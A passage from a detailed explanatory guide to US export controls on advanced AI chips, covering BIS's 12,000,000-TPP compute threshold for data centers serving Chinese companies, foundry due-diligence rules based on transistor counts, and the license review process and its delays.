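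Only the computing power supplied to the companies in question counts toward the 12,000,000 threshold, not the size of the whole data center. An operator with 10,000 H200s is below the threshold if it rents 500 of them to a Chinese company, while an operator with 800 is above it if it rents all of them to that company.

It is less clear whether an operator must add together the computing power it supplies to several Chinese customers, each below the threshold. BIS's explanation refers in one passage to computing power supplied to "an entity" and in others to "companies". Morrison Foerster's summary uses the plural, and the word "aggregate" suggests that the amounts are added together. An operator that rents 400 H200s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies would be wise to assume that it has crossed the threshold.

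Once a data center is over the threshold, the license requirement may also apply to chips for its non-Chinese customers. BIS requires the license for chips destined for use in a data center that will supply computing power above the threshold. Read literally, this includes every covered chip going to that data center, even those in two servers for a local hospital. That may be why Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest.

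### Two data centers counted as one

The 12,000,000 can be at one data center or spread over several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose network lets them pool their resources, divide work among themselves and copy data "as a unified whole". A digital connection can be enough to link them.

*WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an American product that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart with 12 strands of optical fiber. WhiteFibre sells them as one cluster, and customers see a single pool of chips. If BIS counted the two buildings separately, a customer could have nearly twice the threshold in what is effectively one machine.

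Suppose a Dutch cloud company has data centers in Amsterdam and Rotterdam, and neither location triggers a license requirement. A game studio in Shanghai rents 50 servers in Amsterdam and wants another 48 in Rotterdam. Each server has eight H200s.

| Site | H200s | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 400 | 6,332,800 |
| Rotterdam | 384 | 6,079,488 |
| Both | 784 | 12,412,288 |

The studio's order puts the two sites over the threshold if they are linked, but neither site comes near it if they run independently. Who needs the license depends on where the Rotterdam servers come from. If the Dutch company is buying them for this customer and the seller knows it, the seller needs a license before shipping. If they are already in Rotterdam and in use for a Dutch bank, the Dutch company needs a license before it reassigns them to the studio. If the studio takes only 44 servers in Rotterdam,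 the total falls to 752 chips and 11,905,664, and section 744.24 requires no license.

### Later changes of use

The bank's servers need a license because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies this rule to data centers that, after the original export, begin supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must obtain the license.

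According to Morrison Foerster, this obligation applies whether or not that party was involved in the original sale. A company that buys used H200 servers from a bankrupt competitor in Osaka takes it on too, even if the company has never dealt with Nvidia or signed an export document. It must do the same calculation as everyone else before it signs a Chinese customer.

A growing operator needs to check the total regularly. It may lawfully rent 700 H200s to Chinese companies without a license in March, then cross the threshold in April because one customer adds eight servers. A foreign takeover can have the same effect. If a Chinese group acquires a French customer that rents 800 chips, the customer's ultimate parent is now in a D:5 country, and it is safest to assume that the operator needs a license to keep serving it.

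### No allowance for small amounts of American content

Foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American content normally fall outside the EAR under its *de minimis* provision. Morrison Foerster reports that reexporters and others cannot use this provision if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of a use that section 744.24 restricts. The firm calls this a "see-through" provision because a covered American chip stays covered after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign machine.

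A European supercomputer maker might combine covered chips with its own cooling, networking and storage equipment, so that the chips make up a modest part of the machine's price. It would still need a license to send the machine to a data center that it knows will supply a Chinese company with computing power above the threshold.

The 12,000,000 threshold for computing power still applies even though there is no minimum for American content, so a machine with a hundred H200s doesn't become a problem for that reason alone.

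### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show customers. BIS says these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". A Chinese online retailer could therefore rent 1,000 H200s in Frankfurt to recommend products to European shoppers without making the data center subject to section 744.24.

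The exemption benefits a large class of Chinese businesses, but it depends on how customers use the chips, which operators have often been unable to see. The same chip can rank handbags and later train a language model. Cloud companies told BIS in 2008 that they could not see what programs their customers ran, and many customers would still object to being monitored. An operator relying on the exemption will want a contract that limits how the customer uses the chips and a way to detect changes in use.

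A customer may use one rental for both exempt and non-exempt work. Suppose the shopping company keeps 500 chips on recommendations and switches the other 500 to training a chatbot. The chatbot's share is 7,916,000 TPP, which is below the threshold, but the whole rental is 15,832,000 TPP. Whether the operator needs a license then depends on whether it may leave the exempt half out of the count. The operator should settle this with BIS before the customer makes the change.

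The exemption removes only the requirement in section 744.24. If the shopping company wants to own the H200s instead of renting them, the headquarters rule applies, whatever it plans to do with them. A data center in Malaysia may also need a license because of the country it is in.

### How BIS will review applications

BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, which can make renting chips easier to license than buying them. For example, an application to install Rubin chips in Japan and rent them to a Chinese company gets this review. An application to ship the same chips to China does not qualify for the case-by-case review that the January 2026 rule introduced, because Rubin chips are far above that rule's limit of 21,000 TPP.

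The difference makes sense because an operator can cut off a remote customer within minutes, while chips already in a Chinese data center are practically impossible to take back. But the customer keeps any model it finished training before the operator closed its account.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentions cyber-espionage and disinformation among its reasons for concern about remote access, along with the weapons development that prompted the earlier chip controls. An applicant whose customer designs car bodies presumably has a better chance of approval than one whose customer trains large general-purpose models, though BIS has not promised to approve either.

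### What existing operators must do by February 17

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. Inquisitr wrongly reported that it "takes effect in 90 days". A seller that believed this might ship 100 H200 servers to a data center in Osaka in December without the required license, knowing that a Chinese company would rent them all. Johnson also wrongly applied the 90 days to pending chip sales. Sellers have only the separate 30-day provision for goods already on their way, which has its own conditions.

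Data centers that were already supplying more than the threshold to D:5 or Macau companies before the rule appeared have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license if they want to continue. The deadline is February 17, 2027. As BIS describes the requirement, an application still pending on that day does not meet it, so an operator that waits until February to apply runs a serious risk of missing the deadline.

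Before applying, an operator must work out how much computing power it supplies to Chinese companies. It has to list its covered chips, trace the ultimate parent of each large customer, find out what brokers do with the capacity they rent, and decide which of its sites are linked. If the total is above the 12,000,000 threshold and the recommender exemption doesn't help, the operator can apply for a license, reduce what it supplies to the threshold or below, or stop supplying these customers by the deadline.

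An operator that does nothing will "face future export restrictions". This is an odd sanction for a license requirement. BIS has power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and an operator that keeps serving the same customer with the same machines may not be making any of these. But BIS can make it hard for the operator to get more chips, and that threat may be as effective as a fine for a cloud company that must keep buying new hardware to stay in business.

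The grace period covers only existing service. If an operator was renting 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company on November 18, the grace period covers those chips until February 17. A seller would still need a license before sending the operator another 100 for the same customer in January.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

The rule may have made it less clear whether operators' past conduct was lawful. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that gave D:5 and Macau companies remote access. The firm advises operators to assess their enforcement risk as well as their future compliance.

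BIS's explanation of the new control could be read to mean that some past exports also needed a license. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", and describes those controls as already requiring a license to export advanced chips "for", not just "to", companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. On that reading, if a cloud company imported 2,000 H200s in 2024 for the sole use of one Chinese tenant, the chips were "for" that tenant and the exporter should have had a license.

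Operators have good arguments that the headquarters rule did not already cover remote customers. BIS told the industry twice in writing that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and it did not withdraw that advice when it adopted the rule. It presents section 744.24 as a new control, which would have been largely unnecessary if the headquarters rule already covered remote customers. BIS also gives existing operators 90 days to get a license for services they "wish to continue", which suggests that those services were not already unlawful.

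These answers are strongest for an ordinary cloud business with many customers sharing its machines, because BIS was asked about that kind of business in 2008. BIS warned in its letter that any departure from those facts could change the obligations. It would have a better case, though still not an easy one, if an operator filled a building with chips bought for one Chinese company and only that company used them. That arrangement is very different from a pool of machines in which nobody can tell which user is where.

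The dispute also complicates the decision to apply, because an operator that asks for permission to continue an existing service has to tell BIS about a deployment that may be illegal. Operators with dedicated Chinese tenants have particular reason to take legal advice before they file.

### Objections to the threshold and to adding sites together

Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of aggregation as subjects on which companies should consider commenting.

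One complaint is that the 12,000,000 threshold is fixed while chips keep getting faster. It allows 757 H200s but only 85 to 120 Rubin chips, and it may allow only a few dozen of the next generation. This makes sense for security, because the danger comes from computing power rather than the number of chips. But a fixed threshold will also affect more and more ordinary customers. A Chinese bank or carmaker that rents a modest system in 2028 may need as much computing power as an AI developer did in 2023. Unless BIS raises the threshold from time to time, it will require licenses for business it did not set out to control.

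TPP is also a rate, so the threshold measures the size of a cluster, not how long the customer uses it. A company that rents 700 H200s for a year gets several hundred times as much computing as one that rents 800 for a day, but only the second rental exceeds the threshold of 12,000,000. A limit on total use over a period would follow the training of large models more closely, but it would be harder to apply, because a seller has to decide whether it needs a license before anyone has used the chips.

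The treatment of linked data centers is more troubling for large cloud companies. WhiteFibre's two buildings are an easy case, but big cloud companies routinely connect their sites, copy data between them and shift work from a busy site to an idle one. If that makes the sites linked, a company with data centers in 20 countries may have to add up its Chinese customers' use across all of them, and the total would quickly pass 757 H200s. Its suppliers might then need a license for chips going to any of those sites. The words "as a unified whole" support a narrower reading, under which sites are linked only if they operate as one system. BIS could remove much of the uncertainty by saying that backup copies and ordinary internet connections are not enough to link sites.

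Dropping aggregation entirely would be hard to justify because companies already sell clusters that span separate buildings. The present rule counts only what a customer rents within one data center or linked group of data centers, so one operator's figure doesn't show what the same customer has elsewhere.

Companies can submit comments under docket BIS-2026-0628 until January 19, 2027. They can include business secrets, such as customer names, in a confidential version filed alongside a public one. The comment period closes 29 days before the deadline for existing operators, so they should plan on getting a license under the present definitions, even if BIS later changes them.

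## Showing that a chip made abroad is not a restricted one

Nvidia knows whether a chip it sells is an H200, but the factory that makes a chip may not know what it is making. Most designers of advanced chips have no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies, and often use another company to package and test the chips. If a designer passes off an AI chip as a phone processor, the foundry could ship it without realizing that it needed a license.

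In January 2025 BIS issued a rule on when foundries and packagers may rely on a designer's own account of what a chip is. Morrison Foerster calls it the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The November 2026 rule made the January 2025 rule much harder to satisfy for designers in China, Southeast Asia and several other places.

### Why a foundry can't simply check

A foundry knows a chip's size and the process used to make it, but the controls depend mainly on computing speed. In the preamble to the 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained why foundries have trouble measuring speed. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product, which can combine several pieces of silicon, or dies, and be much faster than any one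 of them.

BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds, so foundries had no guidance on a large class of orders.

The foundry may not know who the customer is either. BIS reported persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. In a separate rule the same month, it added 16 entities to the Entity List, 14 of them under China and two under Singapore.

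### Restricted until someone shows otherwise

The 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. A foundry or packager that ships an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. A chip counts as advanced if it is made on a 16/14-nanometer or finer process, or has non-planar transistors. This definition includes many chips for phones, cars and network equipment that have nothing to do with training AI models.

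The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers. A distributor that later sells the same chip classifies it by its actual performance. A chip presumed to be 3A090.a does not always need a license, because that still depends on the destination and the parties to the transaction.

To overcome the presumption that a chip is restricted, the foundry or packager needs either a performance statement from a designer BIS trusts or confirmation from a manufacturer BIS trusts that the chip's transistor count is low enough.

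### Counting transistors

The foundry can provide the count if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries. A packager can also provide it if it is on a BIS list of 24 approved companies, which include Amkor, ASE, Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

BIS allows the manufacturer to estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimeter. If the process fits 150 million and the die measures 180 square millimeters, the estimate is 27 billion. Real designs are rarely packed that tightly, so the true number may be much lower. If the estimate is over the limit, the manufacturer can use design software to count the transistors in the chip's layout file, but some contracts forbid foundries to analyze such files.

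The manufacturer must add up the transistors on all the advanced logic dies in the finished package. Two dies with 18 billion transistors each count as a 36-billion-transistor chip.

The total must be below these limits:

| Year the shipment is completed | With high-bandwidth memory | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | Unclear |
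| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The gap in 2028 looks like a drafting mistake. BIS set one higher limit for shipments completed "in 2027" and another for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter", so read literally, the limit falls back to 30 billion in 2028. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028, but a foundry should confirm that before planning production around it.

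The transistor limits rise only for chips without high-bandwidth memory. BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the applicable limit is an advanced AI chip. A chip above the limit isn't necessarily one, because it can have many transistors and still be poor at AI. For those chips, the designer's own statement matters more.

### Approved and authorized designers

If BIS has approved or authorized the designer, the foundry can rely on a datasheet or other statement from the designer that gives the chip's TPP and performance density and shows that it falls outside 3A090.a. This applies however many transistors the chip has. Apple is an approved designer, so a foundry could rely on Apple's figures to make it a laptop chip with 60 billion transistors. Nvidia is also approved, but the H200 is still subject to the license requirements because its performance puts it in 3A090.a. License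 exception ACM, however, covers 3A090.a chips only if an approved or authorized company designed them.

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies. Most are American, but it also included Infineon, MediaTek, Nokia and Sony. Other companies can apply by email under section 748.16 of the EAR, unless they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The applicant describes:

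- its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to governments or armed forces
- the advanced chips it expects to design, with their classifications, performance and known uses
- how it will keep the required records

The company must also promise to follow the rules and let US officials inspect its premises. The End-User Review Committee, which includes several US agencies, then reviews the company's compliance record, its business relationships, its ability to prevent diversion and the export controls of its home country. A refusal creates no new license requirement, and the company may apply again. An approved company must promptly report important changes, such as a new owner, and BIS can suspend or revoke its status.

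Authorized status is a temporary measure for chip designers headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, such as Japan or South Korea. So far, designers have not had to apply for it. To qualify, a designer must not be located in Macau or a D:5 country or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. It must also agree to give information to the foundry, which passes it on to BIS.

This arrangement was due to end on April 13, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended it to December 31, 2026. After that, a designer that meets the same conditions counts as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days.

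It isn't clear when the 180 days begin. The regulation counts them from the application, so a Japanese designer that applies on December 31 would keep its status until June 29, 2027. But a designer that applied on June 1, 2026 would run out of days on November 28. Unless BIS had approved it by the new year, it would lose its status because it applied early. BIS's summary of the April rule suggests that everyone who applies by December 31 gets 180 days from that date. That reading is more sensible, but early applicants should ask BIS which one it follows.

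### What the foundry collects and reports

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the 3A090.a chips, actual or presumed, they make for authorized designers. Each report lists the designer's name, address and a contact, the products and model numbers, and the quantity sold. BIS gave foundries this duty because only a few companies can make such chips, and each deals with many designers. A foundry does not have to report sales to a designer that has moved to the approved list.

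The report also includes a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Some are simple checks that the company is real, such as whether it has a website and whether public records contradict its account of its business. Others ask whether any company in its corporate family is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, whether its managers overlap with those of a company on a government restricted list, and whether the designer is paying more than the market price.

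A "yes" does not automatically stop the order. A designer in Munich might have a phone number from another country because its sales office is in that country. If the foundry resolves the point, it writes down how and can go ahead. If it can't, it has a red flag and must investigate further before it ships.

### What the November 2026 rule closed

The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption for some designers. The most detailed account comes from a South Korean trade newspaper. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, transistor counts from foundries and approved packagers no longer help if the designer is located in one of the following places, or has its ultimate parent's headquarters there:

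- a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil

Only approved or authorized status still works for these designers. The packager's location makes no difference, so KESM, a Malaysian company on the approved list, can still count transistors for a German designer.

The change is most severe for Chinese designers. A company headquartered in China can't be approved or authorized, so if this account is right, it can no longer overcome the presumption. A foundry in Taiwan would need a license to send it even a modest phone processor made on an advanced process.

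It is less clear whether the change affects Israel, which has a large chip design industry. Israel is in D:4, but the 2023 version of the chip controls exempted it. One account of the change lists D:4 without mentioning exemptions, while the Bureau of Industry and Security says the change affects designers in destinations "which face a license requirement". If Israel is still exempt from that requirement, its designers may still be able to use transistor counts. They need to check the amended note to 3A090.a.

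According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries with transistor counts kept below the limit. BIS says it wants oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. A transistor count can't provide that oversight because it doesn't identify who ordered the chip. An application for approved status, which includes questions about ownership, at least addresses the problem.

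The drawback of the new restriction is that it also covers small, harmless chips. In 2025 BIS thought that a low transistor count reported by a trusted packager was good evidence that a chip was not an advanced AI chip. That evidence is just as good when the designer is in Bangkok, but the packager can no longer use it.

### A Singapore designer with 32 billion transistors

Suppose a Singapore-owned company designs a chip for network switches. The chip has 32 billion transistors, no high-bandwidth memory and a TPP of 900, which is well below every threshold in 3A090. A foundry in Taiwan makes it, and an approved company there packages it and ships it to Singapore. The designer isn't on the approved list. It can't be authorized either, because Singapore is in neither A:1 nor A:5.

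Before November 19, 2026, the packager could not overcome the presumption with a count of 32 billion transistors, because the limit for 2026 was 30 billion. If 32 billion was only the quick estimate, a count from the layout file might have come in under the limit. Otherwise, the designer could have waited until January 2027, when the limit was due to rise to 35 billion, but only for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

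The presumption probably mattered little for deliveries to Singapore at that time, because the license requirement for Singapore came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had promised not to enforce. It mattered more when the packager shipped to a customer in Saudi Arabia, where covered chips needed a license even without that rule.

Since November 19, the packager's count has been no use to this designer, whether it is 32 billion or 5 billion and whatever the year. BIS now also requires a license for covered chips going to Singapore. The packager therefore needs a license to deliver the network chip, even though it is far below the performance thresholds, unless the designer gets onto the approved list. Once the designer is on the list, a datasheet showing the chip's TPP of 900 overcomes the presumption, and the delivery needs no license on account of the chip's performance.

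A Japanese competitor that applies for approval by December 31 can generally keep shipping for up to 180 days while it waits. The Singapore company has no such interim status, so it has to get licenses or hold back deliveries until BIS decides.

### The industry's complaint about delays

This makes it very important how quickly BIS can process applications. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that some people saw the extended deadline as a tacit admission that the agency had fallen behind. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official who is now a trade lawyer, viewed the extension more favorably, saying that designers in allied countries could keep their status without worrying about the 180-day limit.

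The Information Technology Industry Council's members include the major chip designers and manufacturers. Its president, Jason Oxman, called on Congress to give the agencies that carry out economic security policy enough staff, money and "mission clarity", and he supported a proposed $215 million increase in BIS's budget.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has responded to the complaint about time only by extending the deadline, which it said would give companies longer to apply and the agency longer to process their applications. BIS invited comments on the 2025 rule until March 14, 2025, but the April 2026 rule does not respond to any of them. BIS also did not reply to S&P Global's request for comment.

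BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and estimated that they would take 38 hours in total, or about half an hour each. That is hardly enough time to document a company's ownership and the performance and uses of every advanced chip it plans to design. The estimate also predates the November rule, which gives designers in Singapore, Malaysia and the other added countries a strong reason to apply.

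Korean manufacturers worry instead that Samsung's foundry and the Korean packagers could lose orders, even for harmless chips, if small designers without approved status can't get it quickly. 이 reports that these designers were the main users of the transistor counts, and that six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, including Samsung.

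## Applying for a license and going through government review

An exporter that needs a license has to persuade several government departments to accept the sale. The rules give the departments 90 days to decide. The average application took 62 days in 2025, according to official figures, but many chip companies say they wait six months or more.

### Preparing the application

Companies apply online through SNAP-R, the licensing system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations on license processing, requires a company exporting goods from the United States to hold the license itself. For a reexport, such as servers going from Taiwan to Malaysia, an American agent may hold the license for the foreign company, and both are then responsible for using it properly.

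The applicant names every party to the deal: the purchaser, any intermediate consignee that handles the goods on the way, the ultimate consignee and the end user. For the 64 H200 servers going to the cloud company in Johor, a Singapore distributor might be the purchaser and a freight company the intermediate consignee. Leaving a party out is a serious mistake, because the license covers only the parties, items and uses that the application describes.

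The applicant also gives the chips' classification, quantity and value, and enough technical detail for an engineer to check the classification. The fullest public list of what BIS wants to know about an AI chip is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 rule. An applicant using that rule to sell to China must state:

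- the chip's TPP
- its total memory bandwidth, which is how fast it exchanges data with its memory
- its interconnect bandwidth, which is how fast it exchanges data with other chips
- the amount of memory in its package
- its peak power consumption
- any changes to the model's specifications since launch

The same applicant must describe the recipient's physical security and know-your-customer checks, list certain remote users, and make several certifications specific to China. An exporter to Malaysia doesn't have to meet these requirements, but would be wise to volunteer much of the same information, since officials will have similar worries about where the chips might end up.

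The supporting documents usually include a letter explaining the transaction and a signed statement from the customer about how it will use the goods. BIS relies on these papers, and if any of them contains a false statement or hides a material fact, the license is void from the day BIS issued it. This rule covers every document the applicant submits, so a customer's lie may void the license even if the seller believed it.

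The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates that the application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. It used the same figure in its November 2026 notice about affiliates of listed companies, so this is evidently a standing estimate for the form, whatever the product. The figure may be about right for typing in answers that the company already has. In the January 2026 rule, BIS expected 100 more applications a year and estimated that they would take 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes each. At 29.7 minutes each, they would take 49.5 hours. Neither estimate allows enough time to document the security of a data center in Shenzhen and the identity of its remote customers.

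### Who reviews it, and how long they have

The review period starts when BIS registers the application. BIS then has nine days to check the classification and ask for anything missing. By then it should also have approved the application, announced that it intends to refuse it, returned it, or referred it to other departments.

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may each review any application, or tell BIS that they don't need to see a certain type. Defense and State are concerned with items controlled for "regional stability", one of the legal grounds for the chip controls, while Energy concentrates on nuclear proliferation. Officials consider the item, its use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence.

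A department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If it recommends denial, it must cite a basis in both the statute and the regulations. If it misses the deadline, the rules treat it as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the application goes up through a series of committees. The deadlines come from Executive Order 12981 of 1995, which Congress later codified in the Export Control Reform Act:

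| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial processing | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State, Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair alone | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
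| Time to appeal to the President | Head of a dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to exactly 90 days, so the limit leaves time for a dispute to reach the President. An application that everyone agrees on should take about 39 days.

Commerce has the advantage at the first level, the Operating Committee, because it appoints the chair, who can decide without a majority. At the next two levels, the Advisory Committee and the Review Board, the other departments can outvote Commerce. But a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign an appeal to the Advisory Committee, and the department's head must sign an appeal to the Review Board. A Defense Department analyst who opposes a sale therefore can't take the case to the Review Board without persuading the Secretary that it is worth challenging Commerce.

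Under these procedures, a sale can go ahead despite other departments' concerns. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reports that Commerce cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite national security concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. A concern has no formal effect unless a department recommends denial and then appeals in time. The process also requires the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee to meet. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked Commerce whether they were still meeting regularly.

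A review can also take more than 90 days despite the limit. The clock stops while the applicant answers questions or considers proposed conditions, and it can also stop while American officials check the buyer in person or seek assurances from a foreign government. If another department is late with its recommendation, the rules treat that as consent, but an application is not automatically approved when BIS itself is late.

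Some data centers need a license by February 17, 2027 to keep serving their Chinese customers. Even if BIS registers an operator's application on the first day of the grace period, the operator could still be waiting for a decision on the last day. If the review takes 62 days, the 2025 average, BIS would have to register the application by December 17, 2026 to decide it in time.

### Approval, return or refusal

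BIS approves many applications with conditions. A condition may forbid resale, confine the chips to a named site, bar certain people from using them remotely or require reports. The license holder must tell the other parties in writing about the conditions that apply to them, and some licenses also require the holder to get their written acknowledgment. BIS often proposes conditions during the review, so the applicant can object to any that its customer can't meet.

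A license normally lasts four years, but BIS may allow longer for a multiyear project, such as a data center built in phases. For goods, the license sets a maximum quantity and a maximum value. An exporter licensed to ship 64 servers worth $20 million from the United States may not ship a 65th, but if prices rise it may generally charge up to $22 million for the 64, because the rules allow an extra 10% on the value.

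The exporter doesn't need to tell BIS if the price falls or the customer moves to another address in the same country. But it needs a replacement license to add an end user, and it should apply for a new license if another company acquires a party named on the license. BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice, and can order back a shipment already at sea.

Sometimes BIS returns an application without approving or refusing it, either because the sale needs no license or because the application has a serious gap that BIS could not get the applicant to fill. In the second case, the company can file again, but BIS treats the filing as a new application and the 90 days start over.

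If BIS plans to refuse, it must send the applicant a notice of intent to deny within five days of deciding. The notice gives the legal basis and, as far as security allows, the specific reasons. It also lists any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider and an official with whom the applicant can discuss them. The applicant has 20 days to reply. For the Johor sale, the seller might offer to halve the order or accept regular inspections. The refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice unless BIS announces a change of mind by then.

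A company whose application is denied has 45 days to appeal. The appeal goes to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, so the review stays inside the agency. A lawsuit is a poor alternative, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the usual rules that let courts review agency actions. A company that can realistically fix the problem will usually do better to file a new application with a different customer, quantity or set of safeguards.

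### How long licenses really take

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average processing time was 62 days, up from 60 in 2024. The report notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work.

The average processing time for a license application rose from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 62 days in 2025. Warren blames BIS's current leadership, but nearly all of the increase had happened by 2024, under the previous administration. The drop in the number of applications processed is harder to attribute to that administration. By Warren's count, BIS processed 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in an average year from 2019 to 2023.

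The most detailed account of the slowdown is a Bloomberg News investigation from April 2026, which TTNews ran as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that BIS processed about 25% fewer licenses in 2025. A person familiar with the bureau's operations replied that companies had filed 15% fewer applications. If both figures are right, and if BIS processed applications as fast as they arrived in 2024, its backlog would have grown by about 4,000 cases in 2025. This is only a rough guess because both figures come from anonymous sources.

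Chip exporters describe much longer waits than the official average. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports a survey of 31 exporters, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. Of those who answered the question about review times, 56% reported an average of more than 180 days and only 22% reported an average within the 90-day limit. The median was 210 days for firms with China as a main market and 135 days for the others, though there were only seven others. More than half of the firms had lost business because of delays. Some had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications, an expense small companies can't easily afford.

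Industry groups distributed the survey, and firms with bad experiences had more reason to answer it. A second survey has the same weakness. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council. According to Michigan Public's *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), 95% of those companies reported delays, and the council knew of cases that had been pending for more than a year.

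The surveys and the official average can both be accurate. BIS averages all its applications, including those for firearms and fracking equipment, while CSIS asked mainly chip companies. The average also leaves out pending applications, so a difficult China case that BIS sets aside for a year doesn't count until BIS decides it. Several firms told CSIS that their China applications seemed to be stuck at the final stage, waiting for policy guidance from BIS leaders. The committees can't resolve that kind of delay, because they deal with disagreements between departments. For an AI chip exporter, the survey is probably the better guide to planning, with some allowance for exaggeration.

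Approval rates are harder to determine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 85% of nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, according to TTNews, but that figure covers every kind of product. BIS has since become far stricter with companies on the Entity List. It reports granting 16 new licenses for such companies in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 during the Biden administration. A 2025 law requires yearly reports to Congress on certain applications involving listed companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

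On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast used his powers as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to release licensing records for Nvidia and AMD AI chips going to China (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That is 26% of the chips requested, but it is not an approval rate for applications, because BIS may have approved some requests for smaller quantities and may not have decided others.

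### Why the queue is slow

BIS lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, between 2024 and early 2026. Bloomberg found that those who left included at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licensing. Shortly after the Trump administration took office, its officials told licensing officers to stop processing applications, and the pause was still in effect in March 2025. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told staff there was no pause in licensing.

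Kessler also insists on being able to review and veto nearly every license, several people told Bloomberg. BIS handles more than a hundred a day. Spending five minutes on each would fill a working day, so he must be either letting most of them pass with little review or delaying some. The person familiar with the bureau's operations agreed that the administration had taken more control but denied that this had caused a backlog. The White House defends the closer scrutiny as an end to "rubberstamping".

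Some of the staffing problems are older. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined BIS's resources from 2013 to 2024 and found that BIS had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, although its workload had grown considerably, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).

A larger BIS budget may not shorten the wait for a license much. The agency got a 23% increase for fiscal 2026, but Bloomberg reports that most of it is for enforcement jobs, and investigators don't process applications. The proposed $215 million increase for 2027 would more than double the enforcement team, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

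BIS also seems to spend little of the waiting time visiting buyers. In fiscal 2025 it completed 54 pre-license checks, in which officials verify a recipient before approval, or about one for every 560 applications. Most decisions therefore depend on documents and intelligence reports, and a seller that sends thorough evidence about its customer supplies much of what officials know.

### "Is informed" letters

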